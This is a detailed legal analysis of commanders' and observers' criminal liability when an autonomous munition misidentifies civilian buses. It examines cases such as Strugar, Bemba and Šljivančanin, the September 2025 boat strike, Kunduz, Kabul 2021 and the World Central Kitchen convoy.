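The biggest obstacle to command responsibility is that a weapon has no guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon might have knowledge as the Rome Statute defines it, because its sensors can register a circumstance and its code can predict an attack's effects. They do not rely on this suggestion, and it would not overcome the obstacle in the case of the second bus. The munition's software classified that bus as a tank, so even a weapon capable of knowledge would not have known that the target was civilian.

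Their preferred answer is that the outward act of a crime, such as an attack that strikes civilians, is enough to make the commander liable. They give several reasons, and none of them is quite sufficient:

- *Commanders must step in before a crime is complete, when nobody can be sure what the perpetrator intends.* That is true of the duty to intervene. But a court decides on liability afterwards, when it can examine the perpetrator's intent.
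- *Commanders need not know who the perpetrators are, and intent cannot be established for people nobody has identified.* The trial over the shelling of Dubrovnik contradicts this. The judges did not name the gunners, but inferred from hours of fire at a place with no military targets that they meant to hit civilians.
- *Commanders remain liable when a subordinate has an excuse, such as mental impairment.* Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind. Many excuses also presuppose intent. A soldier who shoots a prisoner because someone is holding a gun to his head still means to kill.
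- *Command responsibility punishes the commander's own neglect of duty, not participation in the crime.* This is the best of the reasons, and the ICTY's 2005 trial judgment on the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović supports it. But that judgment also measured the neglect against the crimes that subordinates had committed, so it assumed that there were some.

The argument would also change the law for ordinary soldiers. If the outward act were enough, a captain could be liable as a superior when a sentry honestly mistook an ambulance for an attacking vehicle. Few military lawyers would accept that, and it is hard to see why the captain should be more liable when a classifier makes the same mistake.

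Peter Margulies, an American law professor, would instead adapt the doctrine openly. In a 2017 book chapter, he proposed that commanders be held responsible for what autonomous weapons under their command do and have a duty of "dynamic diligence". This would include frequently checking a weapon's performance and continually adjusting the limits on its use. Spadaro notes that such changes would require an amendment to the Rome Statute, a new treaty or a gradual shift in state practice. She objects that the changes would make whoever is nominally in control liable for negligence, which conflicts with the principle that nobody should be punished without personal fault.

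The duties Margulies sets out would make good standing orders for any unit with these weapons, and a commander who ignored them would be at fault. But under command responsibility, a commander who skipped a performance check would be convicted as the superior in a war crime that no one had committed. A separate offence of negligent deployment, like the one Vuletić proposes, would describe the fault more accurately.

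### The supervisor as the subordinate

Under present law the subordinate must be a person, most obviously the supervisor. The commander beside them gives the orders and can start disciplinary proceedings, so effective control is easy to prove. It is harder to prove that the supervisor committed a crime. Spadaro follows Guénaël Mettraux, who wrote a standard book on the doctrine, in requiring that the subordinate commit a crime in all its elements, including the mental one. If the supervisor honestly believed the label "tank", they lacked the mental element, so the commander is not liable as their superior either.

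The commander can be liable even if the supervisor has not been convicted, has died or acted under duress. Spadaro describes Chantal Meloni's distinction between justifications and excuses. A justification such as self-defence makes the subordinate's act lawful and so clears the superior too, while an excuse clears only the subordinate. An honest mistake about the target also clears the superior, because an element of the crime is missing.

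The commander can also benefit from gaps in the law on omissions. If the ICC held that the supervisor did not "direct" the attack by failing to abort it, the commander could not be liable for failing to prevent that crime. Unless a murder charge succeeded, both might avoid conviction even though they recognised the bus.

The person who launched the munitions may also be the commander's subordinate. If that person launched them knowing they would almost certainly hit buses, that crime was still under way when the second munition locked on. A commander who knew this had to stop it, even if the supervisor was innocent. The prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew, or should have known, about both the software fault and the launcher's state of mind.

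### When only the commander understood the picture

Suppose the supervisor trusted the label, but the commander recognised a bus full of civilians and kept quiet. Command responsibility does not apply because the supervisor committed no crime, even though the commander is more blameworthy.

The prosecutor could instead charge the commander with committing the crime by omission. If the commander was directing the attack, and so had a duty to suspend it, the charge would be about as likely to succeed in each court as one against a supervisor who recognised the bus.

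The Rome Statute also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that person is not criminally responsible. This would fit a commander who told the supervisor, "That's a tank, leave it." It fits a commander who stayed silent much less well, because courts look for control over the other person's conduct, and the silent commander merely took advantage of a mistake. If both charges failed, the commander could still be charged with neglect of duty under military law.

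These rules give commanders an incentive to keep supervisors ignorant of the weapon's faults, because command responsibility depends on the supervisor committing a crime, and a supervisor who knows little about the faults is less likely to commit one. If a commander hid test results from the supervisor for that reason, it would strengthen the case that the commander committed the crime through the supervisor. A commander who forgot to pass the results on would probably escape a war-crimes conviction.

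### Strugar and the shelling of Dubrovnik

The conviction of General Pavle Strugar is a useful precedent for a commander who lets an unlawful attack continue. On December 6, 1991, his troops tried to capture Srđ, a hill above Dubrovnik held by Croatian forces, and his artillery shelled the city's Old Town. The Old Town was a World Heritage site with between 7,000 and 8,000 residents and no military targets. The ICTY's *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2005), a summary that the presiding judge read out in court, sets out what happened:

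- *About 05:50.* The shelling began. Some shells hit the Old Town almost from the start.
- *Between 06:00 and 07:00.* After a protest by European monitors, the Yugoslav defence secretary, General Veljko Kadijević, telephoned Strugar.
- *About 07:00.* Strugar telephoned Admiral Miodrag Jokić, who commanded the forces around Dubrovnik, but did not order him to stop the attack.
- *About 08:00.* The infantry were now close to the top of the hill, so the artillery stopped firing at it and turned its full force on the city.
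- *11:15.* A ceasefire took effect on Strugar's order, but the order reached only some of the units. The infantry kept attacking the hill, and the shelling soon picked up again.
- *Afternoon.* Strugar and Jokić flew to Belgrade to meet Kadijević.
- *Shortly after 16:30.* The shelling had largely stopped.

The attack on the Old Town killed two civilians and damaged 52 buildings, destroying six of them. The trial judges acquitted Strugar of ordering it. He had ordered the assault on the hill knowing that his gunners might shell the Old Town, as they had in October and November, but the judges were not satisfied that he knew this was substantially likely. They also acquitted him of assisting the crime. They convicted him as a superior because by about 07:00 the risk was so clear that he urgently needed to find out what his artillery was doing and stop it if necessary.

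The court sentenced him to eight years in prison. In 2008 the appeal judges held that he had reason to know of the risk before the attack began, so he was also liable for not trying to prevent it. According to Sense Centar, an archive of reporting on the tribunal, the appeal judges added two convictions but cut the sentence to seven and a half years.

Strugar argued in part that he had tried to stop the attack. The full trial judgment by the ICTY (2005) rejects his claim that he gave such an order at 07:00, and adds that even if he had, he would still have been liable for failing to ensure that every unit received and obeyed it. On appeal, the ICTY (2008) accepted that he remained responsible for getting the ceasefire order to all units even though he had left Jokić to pass it on.

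A commander beside a supervisor therefore has to repeat the order "stop that one" or press the button if the supervisor does not react. Strugar had more than four hours between the telephone call and the ceasefire, while the commander in the bus example had about 5 seconds to recognise the second bus and speak. A court could not expect the same follow-up in 5 seconds, but the commander needs very little time to notice whether the supervisor has reacted.

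Jokić's chief of staff, Milan Zec, was more like the commander in the bus example than Strugar was, in that he watched the attack. Zec reached an observation post about two kilometres from the Old Town at around 08:00 and stayed until after 15:00. The trial judges found that he could see the shelling clearly and had full power to stop it. Instead he supported the assault and sent for special explosives to use against the hilltop fort. The tribunal's prosecutors had charged Zec as well but withdrew the case in 2002, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

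The Dubrovnik case is a less helpful precedent on the underlying crime. The gunners shelled the Old Town deliberately for hours, so the judges could easily find that subordinates had committed crimes. In the bus example, the only person who might have committed a crime during the second strike took no action.

### Bemba and the distant commander

Strugar could reach the officer in charge of the guns by telephone, but Bemba was much further from events. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 of his fighters from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into the Central African Republic, to support its president against a coup attempt. Over the next few months they murdered, raped and pillaged. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo but was in contact with his commanders. He warned his troops about their behaviour, set up inquiries and had seven soldiers tried for looting. The ICC's trial judges thought these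 measures grossly inadequate. They convicted him in March 2016 and later sentenced him to 18 years.

On June 8, 2018, the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority first excluded many incidents as outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It then found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for Bemba to investigate crimes in a foreign country, and had wrongly held his wish to protect his militia's reputation against him. In the majority's view, a commander need not take every conceivable measure and may choose the one that disrupts operations least, provided it can reasonably be expected to prevent or punish the crimes. The majority also said judges should not assess that choice with hindsight.

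The dissenting judges, Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, would have upheld Bemba's conviction because they thought he had ample power over his troops and the trial judges had already taken his difficulties into account. Two judges in the majority, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, went further in the other direction and argued that high-level commanders should not have to do their subordinates' work for them. Van den Wyngaert had also been one of the three judges who convicted Strugar. Her positions in the two cases are compatible, because Strugar had the means to stop an attack in progress, while much of the argument about Bemba concerned investigations in another country.

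*Bemba* gives a distant commander a real defence, but a live feed weakens it. Distance can make it hard to find out about crimes and to act on them. The feed removes most of the first difficulty, but the second may remain. A commander who needs 10 seconds to reach the supervisor by radio could not have saved the second bus after the munition locked on, but might have saved it by calling straight after the first strike. A prosecutor would also ask why a commander who was meant to oversee the attack had no open line to the supervisor.

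The commander sitting beside the supervisor can hardly rely on *Bemba*, because ordering an abort required no travel, foreign permission or inquiry, and aborting one munition would barely have disrupted the operation. The commander's best argument is that they expected the supervisor to act. Giving a trained supervisor two or three seconds to press the button would be reasonable, but waiting until the bus was hit would not.

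### The likely result for the second bus

If the commander recognised both buses and did nothing, the result still depends mainly on the supervisor:

| What the supervisor understood | Court that accepts omissions and recklessness | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a civilian bus | Conviction | Uncertain, and probably only for murder by omission |
| Saw a serious risk that it was a civilian bus | Conviction | Acquittal |
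| Honestly believed the label | Acquittal | Acquittal |

The table covers only command responsibility for the supervisor's crime. In the case in the last row, a national court might still convict the commander of killing by omission. For the first bus, the commander is liable as a superior only if the supervisor or the launcher committed a crime and the commander had some warning of it.

### Reporting and investigating afterwards

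Commanders must prevent and punish crimes, and Spadaro notes that failing in either duty can be enough for liability. A thorough report on the second strike would therefore not excuse the commander for letting it happen. A commander who had no chance to stop the strike can still be liable for covering it up, if a subordinate committed a crime.

Dubrovnik is an example of an inadequate response. Jokić ran an inquiry that the judges called a sham. He removed only one officer, an acting battalion commander who had held the post for a day and whose mortars could not reach the Old Town. The captain who had led the assault was promoted eight days after it. Strugar argued that Belgrade had excluded him by giving the inquiry to Jokić, but the trial judges found that Strugar had kept full authority to investigate and discipline those responsible, and had done nothing.

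At 14:00:52 six munitions were still in use. The commander should have halted them, ordered the unit to preserve the recordings and reported both strikes to a higher headquarters. Someone else should run the investigation because the commander might be a suspect. Miller, a US Army lawyer, expects such investigations to need a senior headquarters anyway, since few units have people who can work out why the software failed. If nobody can find the cause, he thinks commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

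Miller also argues that an error is unforeseeable only the first time. That is fair when the same software labels two buses "tank" within a minute, but a later error may have a different cause, such as fog or a damaged sensor. A commander who ordered another launch on the same road the next day, with the fault uncorrected, would be responsible for that order as well as for failing to control a subordinate.

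If a new commander had taken over at 14:01, they would probably not be liable for failing to punish anyone for the earlier strikes. Buchan and Tsagourias say that international courts require the superior to have been in command when the crime happened. They think this is wrong because it lets a crime go unpunished if command changes hands soon afterward. The new commander would still have to deal with the remaining munitions at once.

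## Whether watching can count as assisting or encouraging the crime

An accomplice does not need authority over the person who commits the crime, so accomplice liability could cover people whom command responsibility does not, such as a visiting officer from another unit. International courts have convicted passive people as accomplices on two grounds. An "approving spectator" encourages the perpetrators by being present. A person with a duty to protect the victims can assist the perpetrators by failing to do so. Both grounds require a human perpetrator, because a spectator's approval has no effect on a munition.

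### The approving spectator

The rule goes back to two cases before the German Supreme Court for the British occupation zone after the Second World War. In one, a defendant was present on and off while others devastated a synagogue. He had not planned, ordered or joined the attack, but he knew it was happening and was a long-standing Nazi militant. The court found him guilty of a crime against humanity. In the other, Nazi paramilitaries paraded two political opponents through the streets to humiliate them, and a man in civilian clothes followed the parade and watched. The court acquitted him. ICTY judges compared the cases in 1998 and thought the second man was too insignificant for his silent approval to count.

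The Rwanda tribunal applied the rule to Clément Kayishema, the prefect of Kibuye. The 2001 appeal judgment, quoted in the IRMCT's digest of rulings *Tacit approval and encouragement*, held that his position made his passive presence at massacre sites "tantamount to tacit encouragement". Kayishema had also led some of the attacks, so he was not merely a bystander.

Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, had authority over a region where guards tortured prisoners in camps. In 2007 the ICTY's appeal judges overturned his conviction for aiding that torture because the prosecutor had not proved that his attitude encouraged the guards. They noted that in earlier cases that ended in conviction, the accused had authority and was at or very near the crime scene. Brđanin remained guilty of other crimes.

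The judges in Brđanin's case also explained that this is not, strictly speaking, liability for an omission. The spectator contributes by being there, so the prosecutor need not prove a legal duty to intervene. An observer, who has no such duty, could therefore still be liable under this rule.

The encouragement must contribute substantially to the crime, but the killers need not have depended on it. Grégoire Ndahimana, a Rwandan mayor, was present on April 16, 1994, when attackers killed people sheltering at Nyange parish. He argued that the attackers had already made up their minds, but the appeal judges held in 2013 that this did not matter and that not every attacker had to notice him. They had been stricter in 2010 in the case of Callixte Kalimanzira, an interior ministry official who stood silently through another man's inflammatory speech. They accepted that his silence could signal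 approval, but overturned that part of his conviction because the evidence did not adequately connect his silence with later killings.

To be liable, the spectator must also have a guilty mind. In a ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the judges who tried Tharcisse Muvunyi, a Rwandan army officer, required the accused to know that the perpetrators would see his presence as approval or encouragement. A spectator who is only shocked, or who assumes nobody knows they are there, does not meet that test.

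### Šljivančanin and the duty to protect prisoners

Assistance by omission depends on a legal duty to act. IRMCT's *Aiding and abetting* sets out the other requirements. The accused must know that failing to act assists the crime, and must be aware of the crime's essential elements, including the perpetrator's state of mind. The failure must also have a substantial effect, which the ICTY took to mean the crime would have been substantially less likely if the accused had acted. This is easier to prove than the near-certainty that German courts require for a killing by omission. Failing to use an abort control that worked nine times out of ten would probably meet the ICTY's test.

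The leading case concerns Veselin Šljivančanin, a Yugoslav army major. On November 20, 1991, two days after the Croatian town of Vukovar fell, he was in charge of the force that took prisoners from its hospital to a farm at Ovčara. Military police guarded them there until his commander, Mile Mrkšić, withdrew the guards that evening. Local Serb forces killed 194 prisoners that night.

In 2007 the trial judges sentenced Šljivančanin to five years for assisting the torture of the prisoners, but acquitted him on the murder charges. On May 5, 2009, the appeal judges added a conviction for assisting murder and raised the sentence to 17 years. JURIST's *Successful review of Sljivancanin case marks breakthrough in ICTY jurisprudence* (2010) records that the appeal judges split three to two. The majority held that the law of war obliged him not to leave prisoners with people who might harm them, and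 that Mrkšić's order did not end this duty. The ruling would help a prosecutor's case against a supervisor, whose duty to suspend an attack also comes from the law of war.

The murder conviction depended on what Šljivančanin knew. He had spoken to Mrkšić that evening, and the judges inferred that Mrkšić "must have told" him about withdrawing the guards (ICTY 2010). No witness had heard Mrkšić say it. The brigade's chief of staff, Miodrag Panić, then came forward and testified in June 2010 that he had been present during the conversation, IWPR reported. According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, Panić had not heard Mrkšić mention the withdrawal.

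The judges accepted this as a new fact that made their inference untenable. On December 8, 2010, they removed the murder conviction and set the sentence at 10 years for the torture alone, as the ICTY announced in *Appeals Chamber Grants Šljivančanin’s Request for Review of Judgement* (2010). Although his duty and the deaths were unchanged, the murder case against him failed because it relied on one unrecorded conversation. A live feed from Ovčara could have filled that gap in the evidence only if he had been watching it.

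### Presence through a screen

The ICTY's appeal judges held in 2004 that a person can assist a crime from a distance. In 2013 they acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, after requiring proof that a remote helper had specifically directed the help towards the crime. Another panel rejected that requirement less than a year later. Those rulings mostly concern people who sent something, such as weapons or money. A silent spectator sends nothing, so the spectator's presence must itself assist or encourage the crime, and the judges who decided Brđanin's appeal described that presence as physical.

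It is also uncertain where the crime takes place. If the perpetrator is a supervisor who knowingly lets a munition continue, the crime takes place in the control room, even though the victims die on a road far away. For the purposes of encouragement, a commander sitting next to the supervisor is therefore physically present at the crime, while someone watching from another base is not.

To convict someone who watched in silence, a prosecutor would have to prove that the supervisor knew others were watching, knew that they included someone whose opinion mattered, and took that person's silence as approval. The first point may be easy to prove, since crews often know that others can see their feed. The second is harder, because a supervisor may not know whether the viewers include a general or only a trainee. A general who joined the voice link before the attack and announced their name is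 much closer to Kayishema than one who opened the feed without telling anyone.

Silence from someone watching over a link is ambiguous, because they may have muted the sound, looked away or lost the connection. But in a headquarters where senior officers routinely interrupt strikes by radio, a crew could reasonably treat the officers' silence as permission.

A supervisor who had already decided to let the passengers die could still be encouraged. *Participation in crimes in the jurisprudence of the ICTY and ICTR* discusses the ICTY's 2006 trial judgment on Naser Orić, a Bosnian army commander, which held that nobody can instigate a crime that the perpetrator has definitely decided to commit. Moral support for such a perpetrator can still count as assistance. But if the supervisor did not know that anyone was watching, the watcher's silence had no effect on them.

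Liability also depends on the court. The ICC's purpose requirement for assistance would exclude most people who watched out of indifference or fear. The US Manual for Courts-Martial sets a similar limit. Mere presence does not make someone a party to a crime, but a person with a duty to intervene, such as a security guard, is a party if their inaction was intended to aid or encourage the perpetrator and did so.

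### The boat strike of September 2, 2025

The US attack on a boat in the Caribbean on September 2, 2025, shows how much depends on when a senior official was watching. The government said the boat was carrying drugs. People, not autonomous weapons, made the decisions. The first strike left two survivors, and a second killed them. PBS reported that the military used four strikes in all to destroy the boat, and the attack killed 11 people.

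Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had authorised the first strike. "I watched that first strike live," he said, adding that he then went to another meeting and learned of the second strike a couple of hours later (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He said he "did not personally see survivors" (BBC, *US defence secretary says he did not see survivors before follow-up strike*, 2025). Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second strike after seeking advice from the command's top lawyer.

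The order given before the attack is disputed. The *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth had said to kill the whole crew. The White House denied it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025). Bradley told lawmakers that he had received no order to kill everyone or to refuse quarter. This Is Tucson reported that after that briefing, Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, described the order as "basically: Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat".

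Lawyers also disagree about which law applied. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If so, the law of war allows attacks on enemy fighters but protects the shipwrecked unless they resume hostile acts. Many critics deny there is an armed conflict. If they are right, the people on the boat were civilians, and the killings come under ordinary criminal law and human rights law, which allow the state to kill only in narrow circumstances, such as to stop an imminent threat to life.

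Legal experts consulted for PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) considered striking survivors a crime. A group of former military lawyers alleged "war crimes, murder, or both" in Common Dreams' *Legal Experts Accuse Hegseth of 'War Crimes, Murder, or Both'* (2025). Hegseth said Bradley was right to "sink the boat and eliminate the threat". Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who saw the video, argued that the survivors were trying to right a boat that still carried drugs. That argument depends on the administration's premise that there was a war, and even then it is doubtful that righting a damaged boat counts as a hostile act.

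Whether there was an armed conflict determines which strike matters for Hegseth's liability. If there was none, the strike he watched may itself have been murder, and his liability would come from authorising it, so a prosecutor would not need to rely on his having watched. If there was an armed conflict, the main allegation concerns the second strike. By his own account, he was no longer watching by then and did not know about the survivors, so neither form of passive assistance would fit. His later praise could not have encouraged a strike that was already over. If a prosecutor proved that he gave an order to kill everyone, he would be liable for ordering the crime, wherever he was when it happened.

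Bradley's staff might have believed that Hegseth was still watching the feed after he had left. That belief could have encouraged them, but Hegseth would lack the knowledge that the Muvunyi test requires. When he left is therefore important evidence. The same questions arise for any other senior people who could see the survivors and said nothing.

The first congressional inquiries ended quickly. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in December 2025 that the operation had followed a "lawful process", and his Senate counterpart, Roger Wicker, saw "no evidence of war crimes", according to the Daily Herald and NOTUS. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Wicker's committee, wanted an independent command investigation and asked for the unedited video, audio and chat logs (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation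 of Trump’s Boat Strike Campaign*). Those logs could show who was watching and whether Bradley's staff knew they were. The Pentagon let congressional committees see the full video but refused to publish it, Fox News reported.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the boat strikes had followed the military's six-phase targeting process. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026) lists it as still open on June 30. Because it examines procedure, it will not establish whether anyone committed a crime. In August the Pentagon claimed in a report that the strikes had killed no civilians, according to Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026).

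Smith, who is about to chair the House committee, has promised a new investigation and plans to call in officials who made decisions about the campaign (Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (2026)). In November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of them over the boat strikes. Hegseth replied that every operation had been lawful (Roza's *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (2026)). Impeachment can lead to an official's removal but does not decide criminal guilt, and no one appears to have faced charges over the September 2 attack. The campaign has continued and had killed at least 250 people by December 1, 2026, according to Common Dreams' *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing as Trump, Hegseth Continue 'Murder' Spree* (2026).

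### The commander and the observer in the bus example

Suppose the supervisor recognised the second bus and chose to let the munition hit it. The commander had authority and was beside them, visibly watching the same screen. If the supervisor glanced across, saw no reaction and took that as consent, the commander may have encouraged the crime. But the episode lasted a few seconds, and a supervisor staring at the display may not have thought about the commander at all. A prosecutor would want more evidence, such as an earlier remark that the unit should never waste a munition.

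Assistance by omission fits the commander better. They probably had a duty to suspend the attack, and an order to do so would have made the crime much less likely. But they are liable only if they knew the supervisor was deliberately letting civilians die, not just reacting slowly. Command responsibility requires less knowledge, so a prosecutor who could bring either charge would normally prefer it. The accomplice charge is more useful against someone without effective control, such as a visiting colonel, but it too fails if the court does not regard the supervisor's inaction as a crime.

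The observer at the other base resembles the man who followed the Nazi parade. The supervisor may not have known the observer was watching, and had no reason to care what the observer thought. The observer also had no duty to act, and so is not an accomplice to the second strike. This would change if, after the strike on the first bus, the observer knew what had been hit and said "good hit" over a voice link, and the supervisor heard. Spoken encouragement counts even when the speaker has no rank or duty to act.

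An observer whose orders were to warn about civilians could be charged with assisting by omission. A warning would have helped most if the supervisor had not noticed the bus, but in that case the supervisor committed no intentional crime for the observer to assist. If the supervisor had already recognised the bus, a warning would have added nothing. The charge is strongest when the supervisor was unsure, the observer knew it, and the court accepts recklessness, because a clear "that's a bus" could have led the supervisor to stop the attack.

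## What has happened to people who watched past unlawful or mistaken strikes

Armed forces have far more experience with mistaken strikes by people than by autonomous weapons. Humans fired in every case below, so none shows how a military would treat a supervisor who let a weapon attack by itself. But in each case other people were watching through sensors or could have stopped the firing by radio, and what happened to them is the best available guide to what a supervisor could expect.

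### The Kunduz hospital, October 2015

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130U gunship destroyed a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew was supporting US special forces and meant to hit a compound about 400 metres away that they believed the Taliban controlled.

MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to several American headquarters, and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list. But the crew had taken off 69 minutes early without the usual briefing, and a communications failure on the way left them without the list. When they entered the coordinates of the real target, their sensors showed a field, so they searched nearby and settled on the hospital. They later found the correct building, but a vague description from the ground led them back to the wrong one. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike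 on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) records what followed:

- *01:00 to 02:08.* The crew watched the hospital for most of this time. They saw nine people, none visibly armed.
- *About 02:02.* The ground commander asked for the strike and cited self-defence. The Afghan convoy he said he was protecting was about 9 kilometres from its objective and not under fire.
- *02:07.* The crew sent the target's coordinates to their air headquarters, where nobody plotted them or read them back.
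- *02:08.* The gunship opened fire.
- *02:19.* MSF telephoned the special operations headquarters to say that an airstrike was hitting the hospital. Staff there radioed the gunship to ask about its target but did not order a cease-fire.
- *02:25 or 02:33.* The headquarters realised that the target was the hospital. The investigators give both times.
- *02:37.* The gunship fired the last of its 211 rounds at the hospital.
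- *02:38.* The cease-fire order reached the crew.

The headquarters staff were in the position most like a supervisor's. They had been warned and could radio the gunship, yet the firing went on for another 18 minutes. One exchange helps explain why. Someone asked the gunship whether it had hit the trauma centre "to the south", apparently thinking that the hospital and the target were different buildings. The crew answered that all their fire was on the T-shaped building, which was the hospital. The staff could have ordered a pause while they worked this out, with little risk because the convoy was so far away.

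The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2016) put the deaths at 42, including 14 of its staff. Nobody seems to have established how many people were still alive at 02:19, which a prosecutor would need to know to attribute any deaths to the delay.

The investigators concluded that the ground commander and the crew had broken the law of armed conflict, citing Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. They also found that the ground commander "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by ordering an offensive strike without authority. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, approved these findings.

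Campbell did not conclude that anyone had committed a war crime, because neither the crew nor the ground force knew that the building was a hospital. The *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by US Central Command, which oversaw the war, says the term "war crime" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". That is close to the Rome Statute's standard but narrower than the ICTY's. A court that followed the ICTY would have had to consider how the crew weighed their own doubts. One sensor operator had complained before the attack that the ground controller was "being very vague".

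The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might deserve punishment. Their commanders used only administrative measures, and no one faced a court martial. Some of the 16 lost their commands, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. Boards reviewed three aircrew members' certification to fly. CENTCOM points out that a reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion.

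### The Kabul drone strike, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul's airport, a US drone crew fired a missile at a car that the whole strike team believed was carrying a bomb. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. The video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but according to Said nobody on the team noticed. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* quotes him saying the child was "100 percent not obvious", even to an image analyst. Two minutes is more than ten times the 9 seconds the supervisor has in the bus example, but a bus is much easier to recognise than a small figure in a courtyard.

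Said, the Pentagon investigator of the Kabul drone strike, found no violation of the law of war, no negligence and no dereliction of duty, CBS News reported. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. For example, the support teams operating the surveillance platforms could add information for the strike team only through a secure chat system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the result "an aggregate process breakdown".

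This is a fairly convincing judgement on any one person who missed a faint figure, but a less satisfying one on the whole operation. If ten people each make a small mistake, perhaps none of them is careless enough to punish, even though together they have killed a family. Mistakes with autonomous weapons will often be like this, because the tester, the officer who staffed the post and the supervisor may each contribute a little.

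Said's review left discipline to the chain of command. In December 2021 Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' recommendation, and nobody was punished. CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, had responded to the review by calling for changes to American targeting policy after "twenty years of repeated mistakes".

### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

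The closest parallel to the two buses is an Israeli attack in Gaza on April 1, 2024, because the people responsible had time between strikes to look again. Drones hit three vehicles from the aid organisation World Central Kitchen (WCK) one after another between 23:09 and 23:13.

The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) is the most detailed public account. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, wrote it and watched the unedited drone video, though without sound. Earlier that evening, a guard on one of the convoy's aid trucks had fired into the air, and Israeli brigade staff took this as a sign that Hamas had seized the convoy. The guards later drove north in their own vehicle, while the aid workers drove towards the coast. A drone operator mistakenly thought he saw one of the aid workers' drivers put a gun into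 a vehicle.

After the first strike, two survivors ran to the second vehicle. After the second strike, two people escaped to the third, where nobody survived. The attack killed seven people, probably one in the first vehicle, two in the second and four in the third.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) finished an initial investigation within 72 hours. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) accepted that those who approved the strikes sincerely believed they were attacking Hamas, but called the strikes a serious violation of orders and procedures. Binskin learned that the main violation was that the brigade staff had not identified the second and third vehicles again before hitting them. The division commander had also forbidden further strikes around aid convoys that night, but the staff decided that the order no longer applied once the vehicles had left the warehouse.

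The chief of the general staff dismissed a major and a reserve colonel from their posts and reprimanded three more senior officers. Military prosecutors then took more than two years to decide whether to open a criminal investigation. On August 19, 2026, they announced in the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) that they would not. They acknowledged "serious failures" in how the commanders had concluded that Hamas was in the vehicles, but saw no reasonable suspicion of a crime, given the suspicious signs and the operational circumstances.

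That explanation covers the first strike much better than the other two. The prosecutors' statement does not mention the failure to identify the vehicles again, which probably led to six of the seven deaths. The two Israeli statements also differ on the dismissed major's role. The 2024 statement calls him the brigade's fire support commander, while the 2026 statement calls him its humanitarian assistance officer. According to Binskin, the fire support commander guided the strikes, so he would have had a far better chance than the humanitarian assistance officer to stop the second and third.

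The British, Australian and Canadian foreign ministries called the announcement "shameful", according to The National's *World Central Kitchen deaths* (2026). World Central Kitchen (2026) repeated its demand for an independent commission and insisted that the IDF had a clear view of marked vehicles. Binskin partly contradicts this, finding that the drone operators could not see the roof logos at night, but poor visibility is also a reason to check again before firing a second time.

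### Lesser charges

People found not to have committed a war crime may still face other charges. Binskin noted that a culpable mistake might lead to a charge of disobeying orders, such as rules of engagement, rather than unlawful killing.

The most obvious American charge is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency" (inefficiency without a reasonable excuse). A supervisor who was looking at a phone could be guilty. But a soldier who tries hard and lacks the ability is not, which protects a supervisor who watched attentively but could not keep up.

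Negligent homicide, under Article 134, requires simple negligence, which means the accused took less care than a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same circumstances. The offense expressly covers deaths from a failure to act. Involuntary manslaughter is more serious and requires culpable negligence, a disregard for consequences that the accused should have foreseen.

Section 14 of Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law punishes a military commander who intentionally or negligently fails to supervise a subordinate properly, if the subordinate then commits a crime under the code that the commander could have foreseen and prevented. A commander who knowingly lets the crime happen falls under section 4 instead and faces the same range of punishment as the subordinate.

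| Offence | State of mind | Maximum imprisonment |
|---|---|---|
| Dereliction of duty (US) | Neglect or culpable inefficiency | 3 months, or 18 months if it causes death or grievous injury |
| Dereliction of duty (US) | Wilful | 6 months, or 2 years if it causes death or grievous injury |
| Negligent homicide (US) | Simple negligence | 3 years |
| Involuntary manslaughter (US) | Culpable negligence | 10 years |
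| Breach of the duty of supervision (Germany, section 14) | Negligence | 3 years |
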